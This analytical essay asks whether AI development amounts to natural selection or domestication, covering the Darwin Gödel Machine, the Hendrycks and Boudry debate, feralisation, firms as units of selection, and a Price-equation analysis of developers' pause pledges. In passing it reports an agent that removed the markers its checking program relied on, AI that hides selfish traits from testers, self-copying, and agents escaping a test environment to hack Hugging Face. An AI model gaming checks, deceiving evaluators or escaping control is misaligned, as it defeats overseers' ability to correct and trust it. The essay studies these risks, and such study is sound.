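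A program can also do the choosing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, all using the same unchanging language model. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, has it rewrite its own code, and tests the offspring on programming problems. Offspring that can still edit code join the archive even if they score worse than their parent. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, so an agent with four offspring is a fifth as likely to reproduce as an equally good one with none. This keeps unpromising lineages going in case they later produce better agents. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several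 programming languages. The system did worse without the archive, and also when agents did not improve their own ability to make improvements.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts all this as domestication, because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. That seems right, but breeders don't always get what they want. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce agents' false claims of having run tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on.

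### Selfish or domesticated

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would eventually rule the world. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known modern argument for something like this. Its premises are that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, that competition will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection favours selfish systems. If all three are true, the most influential AIs of the future will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

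Hendrycks interprets Lewontin's conditions loosely. He expects AIs to vary because an army, a company and a private user want different things from them, and because a group of different systems tends to make better decisions than a single system. Inheritance, which he calls retention, requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. A model trained from scratch would qualify if its makers reused an earlier model's architecture and data, so Llama 3 would inherit from Llama 2 even though it took none of Llama 2's weights. As for fitness, he argues that accurate or cheap AIs will spread, but so will AIs that only appear useful and AIs that are hard to switch off.

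Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but think this establishes very little. The conditions leave open where variation comes from and what decides which variants reproduce, so dog breeding and natural selection in the wild both meet them. AI is also some way from the clear biological cases in Godfrey-Smith's scheme, since designers make large changes on purpose and lineages borrow from one another.

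In the premise about selfishness, Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner and he fathers more cubs. Among AIs, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it should do better on average, which would lead its owners to make more copies of it. Hendrycks doesn't expect the usual sources of altruism to protect people. Reciprocity lasts only as long as people have something to offer in return, and kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another.

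Boudry and Friederich begin their reply with the example of dogs. Breeders have often selected for meekness and obedience, and people commonly kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding. Dog breeding involves variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, yet its result is close to the opposite of selfishness. The difference is who controls reproduction, which biologists commonly use as the test of domestication. By this test, house cats are at best half domesticated, since most choose their own mates, and an animal that regains control of its reproduction has gone feral. People still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, so AI is domesticated. Whether breeding counts as natural selection is a question of definition, but Hendrycks uses the broad sense, which includes breeding, to claim that selection will occur, and the narrow sense, blind selection, to predict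 what it will produce.

This criticism is largely fair. One can describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating people into copying them by producing floppy ears, and that comes close to being selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but it doesn't make spaniels a threat to human control of the future. If "selfish" covers every trait that helps a thing spread, selection favours selfishness almost by definition, and the prediction that AIs will seize power needs a separate argument.

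A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this and give the example of an army that breeds AI for lethality. Hendrycks's list of selfish behaviour also includes products that make it hard for people to stop using them, which can do harm even while people control every copy.

An AI that understands how people are selecting it might hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that this already assumes some selfishness. They add that for selfishness to build up in a truly Darwinian way, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without any developer noticing and selecting against it, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Their answer is good but incomplete, because selection can spread a trait it didn't create. If training sometimes produces deceptive variants by accident, and tests remove only the clumsy ones,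 the skilful ones will survive.

Hendrycks's evidence for competition is the history of AI since 1997, when IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using rules that its engineers could read. Modern systems learn for themselves and have abilities that their makers don't anticipate. Hendrycks argues that each step gave up some transparency for performance, and that commercial rivalry will continue the trend. He accepts that this is a matter of degree, and that the intensity of selection depends on how quickly AIs adapt, how many different ones exist and how fiercely their makers compete.

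Boudry and Friederich give two counterexamples to the idea that competition always reduces safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They admit that AI differs from both. A nuclear reactor can fail in a fairly small number of ways that engineers understand, whereas general AI might cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than neural networks. For most of history, though, breeders knew nothing about genes, and they accepted some accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. So neither ignorance nor competition makes selection blind. The examples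 also show that safety depends heavily on what customers and regulators punish.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. The standard digital example of an ecosystem is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, and parasites of those parasites, evolved in it without anyone selecting for them.

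The distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral, but its authors find it less reassuring. They argue that breeders have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that hardly affect control, such as coat colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what lets people control other species. Others also obtain copies of many AI models and select among them. A developer may breed for docility, but a social media platform might select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

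Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and today's programs are far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He adds that medieval crops and dogs also had many selectors, thousands of breeders with different aims, and that variety among breeders, if anything, makes it less likely that all lineages will converge on one type, selfish or otherwise. In his view, a company that breeds an addictive chatbot does harm in the way a tobacco company does, because of what its people want.

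The comparison with chess may not hold for agents that use computers. A chess program can only make chess moves, so becoming stronger doesn't let it act on anything else, while an agent that becomes better at using computers also becomes better at evading restrictions on them. Selecting for ability could therefore also make agents harder to control, which no breeder wants. How often ability and uncontrollability go together has to be measured, and neither side of the debate offers a figure.

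PNAS later published a shortened version of Boudry's essay as a letter, "Domesticated, not feral". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) focus on what testing can detect. They call evaluation of complex AI "phenotypic", meaning that testers observe behaviour and not the mechanism behind it, and point out that this limits testers' ability to find rare catastrophic failures.

Some invented numbers show how serious this limit is. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks will miss the fault about 90% of the time. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day. The developer can't select against a fault that never appears during testing.

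Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that this was true of all breeding until recently, since people chose dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is correct, but a fault in one puppy can spread only to its descendants, over years, whereas a fault in a set of weights is present in every instance from the day of release. A developer that alone holds the weights can, however, withdraw the model just as quickly.

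The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle as governments adopted it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that society should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which kept people burning coal, and to genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness. He allows that the narrower principle against catastrophes proposed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might apply, but doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether AI would want to dominate anyone. In his view, a deployed model that appears to deceive is imitating the people whose text it learned from,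 and gains nothing by the deception because its future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes it.

This last claim may be too strong. Customers and voters affect how many copies of a model run, and developers train later models partly on how people responded to earlier ones. A model that misleads its users in ways they like can therefore leave more descendants. This feedback is slow and passes through the developer's decisions, which supports calling the process breeding.

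Both sides agree that AI reproducing by itself in the open would be dangerous and that people should prevent it. The reply also cites recent tests in which AI systems copied themselves without human help, and suggests that this could lead to an ecosystem. Commenters on Boudry's later essay brought up the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. Such an escape would start an ecosystem only if the escaped agents made copies that varied and competed.

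Domestication often makes animals and plants less able to live in the wild, but many have returned to it, according to the review *Getting Back to Nature*. Biologists call this *feralisation*. Feralisation might be easier for AI. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports an argument from the PNAS paper that a language model could work out which abilities it lacks for survival and then find code that supplies them, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other species.

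Once a population of self-copying AIs existed, imperfect attempts to remove it could make it harder to remove, as antibiotics can with bacteria. If 100 of a million copies can evade a clean-up that destroys 99% of the rest, evaders make up about 1% of the remaining copies after one clean-up, half after two and 99% after three. If the survivors multiply between clean-ups, the last copies are both numerous and resistant. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without catastrophe. Parasites seldom exterminate their hosts, but they usually depend on them, and it isn't clear that AIs would always depend on people.

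The argument about how close AI is to an ecosystem is hard to settle while nobody has said what would count. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators look for a working evolutionary loop in the whole system around a model. They list five properties to assess:

- whether the system can start new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
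- whether something generates variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- whether rewards, benchmarks, popularity or evasion create selection
- what the system can reach, for example cloud servers, web browsers or robots

They would also have developers keep lineage records for prompts, memories, adapters and merges, and make release depend on conditions such as no unsupervised deployment by the system itself, no acquisition of cloud computing on its own, and shutdown tests set in advance.

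The Darwin Gödel Machine makes new agents, passes on their code, generates variation and selects by benchmark, so it has at least four of the five properties on the list, although people control every criterion. A checklist of this kind can identify evolution, but it can't distinguish selection by a breeder from selection by an ecosystem without the release conditions, which keep reproduction under human control. Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds but don't say how much persistence or variation would be too much, and most of the conditions are prohibitions or requirements.

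### Who selects the breeder

In an appendix to his 2023 paper, Hendrycks addresses the objection that people are breeding AI. He argues that the people who formally choose which AIs to keep usually choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

A developer selects among its variants, and at a higher level customers, investors, regulators and armies select among developers. How freely a developer can breed for safety therefore depends on how much performance it can give up before competitors displace it. The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of that amount.

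Suppose the developer discards those of the earlier 27 variants that fail a safety check, and two thirds of them fail. If passing is unrelated to the score, the best of the remaining 9 scores on average 14.9 points above the mean in the test, and 7.4 points of that advantage last. Without the check, 10 points lasted, so the check reduces the lasting gain by 2.6 points. The reduction would be larger if more able variants tended to be more unruly and so failed the check more often.

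Now suppose two developers of equal size compete, and only one uses the check. The other, careless developer always releases a model with the unsafe trait. If each point of real performance adds 2% to a developer's growth in every round of releases, the careless developer grows about 5.2% faster and runs 62% of all instances after ten rounds. But if users who suffer from the unsafe trait leave, cutting the careless developer's growth by 10% a round, its share after ten rounds is only 37%.

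Each developer in this example has complete control over which of its models reproduce, so both are breeders by the test of domestication. All instances at one developer are alike, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero and the trait's spread depends on the between-group term. The people who choose between the developers, not the developers themselves, determine whether the trait spreads, and they may be choosing on price and speed without considering the trait.

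Hendrycks is right that competition constrains breeders, but that doesn't make their selection the kind of natural selection that produces lions. Kennels that sell family pets also compete, and the competition favours gentle dogs. Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are competing to build better-aligned models and that scores on alignment tests have risen. However, the limits of testing apply to those scores too. In passages Boudry quotes, the PNAS paper predicts the opposite, that markets will reward an early release over a safe one.

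Which of these happens probably depends on whether buyers suffer the harm themselves and can tell where it came from. After an air crash, everyone knows which airline was flying. An AI system that slowly makes its users dependent, or that harms people who aren't its customers, may cost its developer nothing unless a court or regulator steps in. The aviation example therefore supports regulation at least as much as it supports trust in markets.

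Some proposals would remove the upper level of selection. According to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, the PNAS paper recommends that the reproduction of AI systems stay under centralised human control, which must be "absolute and complete". A single controller could give up the 2.6 points, because no rival would take its customers. It could also breed for its own purposes, and no competitor would expose a mistake in its criteria. If several governments each controlled their own AI in this way, selection would continue among governments, and a country that bred carefully would have the same difficulty as a careful company if other countries didn't. Hendrycks therefore asks companies and nations to cooperate in ending the competition.

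## AI developers as units of selection

Selection among AI developers can produce adaptations only if later developers inherit traits from successful ones. Economists have debated for decades whether this happens among firms.

### Routines as a firm's genes

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) is the best-known case for treating firms as things that evolve. On their account, a firm's routines are what persist. A contributor to *Routines or Practices?* (2007), an online discussion of the idea, says the term covers "all regular and predictable behavioral patterns of firms" and gives franchising as an example. A restaurant chain installs its existing procedures in each new branch, so the branch behaves much like the others even though their staffs have never met. An AI developer has routines for filtering training text, for deciding when a model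 has passed its tests and for handling an outage.

Some routines hardly change for years, but firms that depend on new products have to keep revising how they develop them. An AI developer's payroll system probably changes less from year to year than its training recipe does. So a firm may pass on some traits to its later self very faithfully and others hardly at all.

*The firm as an interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) applies Hull's scheme to firms, with routines and individual people's habits as the replicators, and firms and similarly cohesive organisations as the interactors. When a developer wins customers, all its routines govern more of the industry's work, including any that didn't help win those customers. Habits matter too, because an engineer who always reads a sample of the training data by eye will probably do the same at the next employer.

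Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025) extends the analogy to firms that run AI agents. It gives a multilevel Price equation with separate terms for selection between groups, among a group's human members and among its AI agents. Two further terms link the fitness of the people to the performance of the agents, and the reverse. One of these would be positive in a company that promotes managers when their agents do well. But all the terms are covariances, so the equation has no transmission term and would miss the change if a company rewrote one of its own rules.

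Economists have applied the Price equation to firms, as *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies it to the rules of online communities and labels everything outside the selection term "stochastic". That label doesn't suit companies, whose leaders often change rules on purpose.

### Selection without faithful copying

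Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, accepts that corporations compete, die and occasionally produce offspring. He denies that this is the kind of evolution that makes eyes and wings, mainly because the offspring don't resemble their parents closely enough. Much of a corporation's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be copied. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, he argues, the effects of selection can't accumulate over more than about four generations.

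A little algebra makes the point more exact. Suppose that selection in each generation picks parent firms that are *S* above the current average in some trait, and that each daughter firm keeps a fraction *r* of its parent's distance from the level that firms have without any inheritance. If *x* is the average distance now, the next generation's is

*x′ = r(x + S)*

and the average stops rising when *x = rS/(1 − r)*. If daughters keep half, selection never gets the industry further than *S*, or one generation's worth. If they keep 80%, the limit is *4S*, which matches Yudkowsky's four generations. DNA has about one error per hundred million bases copied in each generation, so the limit is so remote that it hardly matters.

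Selection on DNA also takes many generations. Yudkowsky says a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, which matches the usual formula for a population of 100,000. He adds that corporations would be at most ten generations old even if they copied themselves perfectly.

Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent corporations go bankrupt and that the survivors are therefore more competent on average, but he compares this to stars. A star that burns for longer is more likely to be in the sky at any given time, but new stars don't inherit its longevity, so nobody expects stars to have intricate organs for burning longer. He attributes the intricate features of corporations to the people who design them. He argues that a person can propose a design that takes a thousand bits to specify, and bankruptcy then adds a handful more. Picking one survivor out of sixteen firms, for example, supplies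 four bits.

His essay ends with conditions, stricter than Lewontin's, for evolution to produce complex adaptations. Reproductive success must stay correlated with the same characteristics, inheritance must be accurate over long stretches, new members must frequently make up a large part of the population, and all of this must continue through many rounds. Developers fall short on at least the last three.

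In the comments, one reader pointed out that a single round of selection can have dramatic results without building anything complex. The reader imagined self-copying nanomachines with a circuit that stops them from copying. A mutant whose offspring lack the circuit can take over without improving in any way. This matters for AI because the traits that worry people may be simple. "Continue training even if the safeguards aren't ready" is a short instruction, and a developer that follows it needs no further change for selection to favor it.

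Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that companies keep their routines mostly in people's heads. A developer that hands work to AI agents keeps more of its routines in prompts, skill files and code, which it can copy exactly. This makes copying more faithful inside the company, for example when it opens a new office or doubles a team of agents. Daughter firms benefit less, because departing employees may remember the files but can't lawfully take them.

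### Productivity growth in other industries

Economists have a way to measure how much of an industry's improvement comes from selection. They measure its productivity as an average over firms weighted by market share, which can rise because firms get better, because better firms grow, or because firms open and close. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, sets out the version that Melitz and Polanec published in 2015. If *S₁* and *S₂* are the average productivity of surviving firms before and after, *N* that of new firms with market share *n*, and *X* that of closing firms with market share *x*, then

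*change = (S₂ − S₁) + n(N − S₂) + x(S₁ − X)*

The second part is positive only if new firms are better than the survivors, and the third only if the firms that closed were worse.

| Firm | Share before | Productivity before | Share after | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 40% | 104 |
| B | 30% | 120 | 40% | 120 |
| C, which closes | 20% | 60 | | |
| D, which opens | | | 20% | 125 |
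| Industry | 100% | 98 | 100% | 114.6 |

The survivors' average rises from 107.5 to 112, which contributes 4.5 points. The arrival of D contributes 0.2 × 13 = 2.6, and the closure of C contributes 0.2 × 47.5 = 9.5, for a total of 16.6. Olley and Pakes's older method splits the survivors' 4.5 points in two. The unweighted average of A and B rises by 2, and the remaining 2.5 comes from customers moving from A to B.

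More than half of the improvement in this industry therefore comes from the one-time selection that Yudkowsky concedes. Only 2 of the 16.6 points come from firms getting better at their work.

Real industries differ in how much of their productivity growth comes from new businesses replacing less productive ones. The economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that improvement inside existing factories accounted for about half of productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, and the opening and closing of factories for about a quarter. In American retailing in the 1990s, nearly all the growth came from new shops that replaced less productive ones, and large national chains opened many of the most productive new shops. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues later found that among surviving manufacturers in the United States and several European countries,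 improvement within firms again contributed more than shifts of market share towards more productive firms.

The manufacturing results support Yudkowsky's view, since most of the change among established firms happened inside them, where people redesign things. The retail results fit Nelson and Winter's view better. A chain that opens a hundred shops copies its routines a hundred times with good fidelity, and customers choose between those shops and the local ones. But the offspring are shops and the parent is a single company, so the routines multiply while the number of companies may even fall.

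The decompositions can't show how improvement within a firm comes about. If managers try ten ways of organising a warehouse and keep the best, the result counts as within-firm improvement even though it came from selection. This is an example of Frank's equivalence, in which selection at a lower level appears as imperfect inheritance at the level above.

### Spin-offs

Companies can also reproduce in a way closer to biology, when employees leave to found a rival. The economist Steven Klepper traced the ancestry of American car makers and of firms in several other industries to see whether these spin-offs resemble their parents. Leading car makers produced more spin-offs than weaker ones, and their spin-offs survived longer. The managers who founded Hudson, for example, came from Olds Motor Works, an early leader in Detroit. Similarly, in semiconductors, employees left Fairchild to found Intel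 and many other companies.

Klepper explained this as inheritance, in which founders take with them what they learned at the parent firm, including how to organise production and which customers to pursue. Hodgson and Knudsen's theory predicts such inheritance if people's habits are replicators. This inheritance is evidence against any strong claim that corporations have no heritable traits.

The daughter firms of leading companies may succeed for reasons other than inheritance. Leading firms hire able people, who would probably have founded good companies wherever they had worked. Investors may also be readier to fund someone from a famous firm. Puppies may likewise be large because their mother was well fed and not because they inherited her size. To tell inheritance from these other causes, one would need to know whether daughter firms resemble their parents in particular practices, such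 as how they test a product, and not just in success.

Klepper also found that many spin-offs begin with a disagreement, when employees want to pursue something that management has rejected. Such a company starts out different from its parent on the point in dispute and probably similar in many other ways. Its founding therefore provides both inheritance and variation, which evolution by selection requires, though the founders choose the variation.

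### OpenAI's daughter firms

Former OpenAI staff have founded several other AI developers. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI researchers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* treats such "safe superintelligence" ventures as part of a wider trend in the industry.

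Anthropic fits Klepper's pattern well. Its founders left OpenAI, then the leading firm, after differences over its direction. Several had worked on GPT-3 and on research into how models improve with scale, and they then trained large language models by the same broad approach. Seven co-founders can leave a firm together, as part of a buffalo herd can leave the rest, though Yudkowsky is right that a chief executive can't divide.

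Anthropic also differs from its parent, OpenAI. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token, while most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. An independent body elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and the company's founders expect to keep special voting rights after the sale of shares. Safe Superintelligence differs even more from OpenAI, because it began with no plan for a commercial product before reaching its ultimate goal. Nobody can estimate heritability from three daughters of one parent.

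OpenAI's success looks different under the two kinds of multilevel selection. MLS2 counts daughter groups, and OpenAI has at least three. For MLS1, a natural measure of a developer's output is run-rate revenue, its recent sales projected over a full year. Between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026, OpenAI's run-rate revenue doubled while Anthropic's grew about sevenfold, so OpenAI lost share to Anthropic, one of its daughters. If the two are counted as one lineage, as Harris would count them if they were programs, the lineage lost nothing when share moved from one to the other.

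The small number of generations is a bigger obstacle for MLS2. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and Anthropic more than five years later. At that rate, selection among founding teams will take a very long time to refine anything. Market share can change much faster. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's rose from 0.45 to 1.6 in some seven months, a factor of about 3.6. A developer with 1% of a two-firm market would hold 63% after four such periods. A 3% advantage takes hundreds of generations to have its full effect, but growth advantages among AI developers have been far larger.

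### The pause pledge

We can follow both terms of the Price equation through real events using one trait, a developer's pledge to pause training. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's move to public markets, quotes the company's statement that the policy's system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outruns the safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the February 2026 version.

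Let a developer's trait *z* be 1 if its published policy commits it to pausing development when safeguards are inadequate, and 0 otherwise. The population consists of Anthropic and OpenAI, each weighted by run-rate revenue. Anthropic's figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Revenue Reportedly Soars Past $65B, Surpassing OpenAI's $40B*, and OpenAI's comes from Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

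| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue, end of 2025 | $9 billion | over $20 billion | $29 billion |
| Run-rate revenue, July–August 2026 | over $65 billion | over $40 billion | $105 billion |
| Share at the start | 31% | 69% | |
| Share at the end | 62% | 38% | |
| Fitness (growth factor) | 7.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Suppose first that only Anthropic held the pledge. The average of *z*, weighted by revenue, was then 0.31 at the end of 2025, and it was 0 by the summer, when neither company held it. The selection term asks what would have happened to the average if both companies had kept their policies, so it is Anthropic's gain in share:

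*0.62 − 0.31 = +0.31*

The transmission term takes Anthropic's change in *z*, from 1 to 0, and weights it by Anthropic's later share:

*0.62 × (0 − 1) = −0.62*

The sum is −0.31. Read naively, selection favoured the pledge strongly and a single decision by its holder more than wiped out the gain.

Half of that −0.62 arises only because Anthropic's share grew. Economists often use a version of the decomposition that measures change within firms at their original shares and adds a separate cross term, the change in share times the change in policy. In that version, the shift of share contributes +0.31, the change of policy −0.31, and the cross term another −0.31. The Price equation includes the cross term in transmission. Both versions are valid, but a reader who sees only −0.62 might think that Anthropic's decision affected twice as much of the market as it did when the company made it.

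The date of the decision matters even more, but the calculation above ignores it because it compares only two moments. If Anthropic had a share *s* of the two companies' revenue when it dropped the pledge, the selection term up to that point is *s* − 0.31 and the transmission term is −*s*. After that, neither company has the pledge, so it can't covary with growth, and selection on it is zero.

*Race to a Trillion*, a commentary on the two companies' finances, gives a rough idea of *s*. It cites business spending data from the payments company Ramp, in which Anthropic's share rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March and OpenAI's fell from 46% to 35%. Before that change, Anthropic had about 35% of the two companies' combined share, so selection contributes +0.04 and transmission −0.35. In early April, Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion and OpenAI's was $24 billion, which puts Anthropic at 56%. So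 most of the apparent selection for the pledge probably took place after the pledge was gone.

### Who held a pledge

The first calculation also depends on scoring OpenAI as 0, which is hard to defend without qualification. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 allowed it to develop a model further only if the model's risk, after safeguards, scored "high" or lower. The 2025 revision looks like a conditional pledge, since it required safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capabilities but let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

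Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the older policies differently, saying in September 2026 that such frameworks, including Anthropic's, had focused mainly on the deployment of finished models (Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). That would support a score of 0 for OpenAI and cast some doubt on the 1 for Anthropic. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports a longtime critic's claim that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses. So at least some staff took it as a commitment to stop.

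Anthropic's score after February is also uncertain. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This conditional pledge is weaker than the old one but may still have some value.

OpenAI has recently acted as if it held a pledge, and one could reasonably say that it acquired this trait during 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training for models intended for deployment, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier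 RL Training* reports that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI proposes that progress past each capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards.

| Anthropic's pledge | OpenAI's pledge | Average at start and end | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held, then dropped | None | 0.31 to 0 | +0.31 | −0.62 |
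| Held, then dropped | Held throughout | 1 to 0.38 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Held, then dropped | None, then adopted | 0.31 to 0.38 | +0.31 | −0.24 |
| Held, then half kept | None | 0.31 to 0.31 | +0.31 | −0.31 |

If OpenAI held a pledge throughout, both companies started with the same trait, so selection had no variation to act on and the whole fall of 0.62 is due to transmission. In the last row, Anthropic's conditional pledge counts as a half, and the average doesn't change. The November statement came after the summer figures, but the autumn run rates give nearly the same shares, so the timing barely affects the third row.

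In every row the transmission term is negative and at least three quarters as large as the selection term. The numbers support little more than this. Whether the industry as a whole became less committed to pausing depends entirely on how one reads the policies, and the readings behind all four rows are defensible.

### How good the revenue figures are

The revenue figures are less troublesome than the scores, but they have problems too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic annualises 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges, and that the company cautions that no outside party has verified the result. OpenAI uses a different method. In the autumn, investors heard that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 70%, added that to the August figure of $40 billion and arrived at roughly $70 billion. Business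 Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts the true September figure at about $50 billion.

The error would have made a large difference. Comparing $70 billion with Anthropic's $65 billion gives Anthropic 48% of the total, with a selection term of +0.17 and a transmission term of −0.48. With the corrected $50 billion for September and Anthropic's $81 billion for October, Anthropic has 62%, the same as in the summer. *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (The News) gives a more exact figure of $21.4 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025, which lowers Anthropic's starting share by only one percentage point.

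Booked revenue gives a similar result. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, which puts Anthropic's share of their combined revenue a little above 25%. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic booked $16.8 billion. OpenAI would earn $12.5 billion in a quarter at a run rate of $50 billion, and its run rate was probably lower for part of that quarter, so Anthropic's share was probably at least 57%.

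Other measures of fitness could change the answer much more. OpenAI's products have more than a billion weekly users, so weighting by users would probably leave OpenAI with most of the population and make Anthropic's decision look minor. Profit would be an even stranger measure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue, while Daily Sabah reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same half-year.

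### Expected losses

These figures don't suggest that customers chose Anthropic for its pledge. *Anthropic's IPO* attributes the company's rise to its early focus on coding, and on that account the pledge accompanied the rise without causing it. The figures also don't show that dropping the pledge helped, since Anthropic was growing quickly before and after.

Competition may still explain why the pledge was dropped. Unlike a gene, a company can change because it expects to lose, and Anthropic's new condition is about competitors. If leaders drop a burdensome commitment to avoid falling behind, the change appears in the transmission term even though fear of selection caused it. An industry could therefore lose its careful policies without any careful company shrinking or failing, and this kind of decomposition can understate how much rivalry shapes what developers do.

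OpenAI makes the same complaint. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. Its share of the two companies' run-rate revenue was about 38% both in August, before the pause, and in the autumn figures. This rough evidence suggests the pause hasn't yet affected sales. But OpenAI's latest figure is from September itself, and customers can't leave over a delayed model until a rival offers something better.

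## National AI ecosystems as units of selection

A national AI ecosystem is a country's developers together with the universities, data centres, laws and public money they depend on. Many people talk about countries as competitors in AI, with China or the United States ahead. This differs from competition between companies, since revenue that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI doesn't change the American total. National ecosystems are units of selection only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions. Fitness here is measured by growth in a country's share of model use, or in the share of new models that are derived from its models.

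### What a country could pass on

A country's AI sector this year is the offspring of the same country's sector last year, and it inherits most things by keeping them. Power stations and grids last for decades, and laws stay in force until someone changes them. Researchers train their successors but can emigrate. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so a country mainly inherits its ability to make or buy them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips China can buy. Public funding lasts as long as the budget or plan behind it.

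Norms about releasing weights are harder to attribute to national ecosystems. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces official Chinese support for open development from the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 to the 14th Five-Year Plan, which made open source part of national digital strategy. But American policy also favoured open-source AI before the chip restrictions tightened, so official encouragement alone wouldn't distinguish the two countries.

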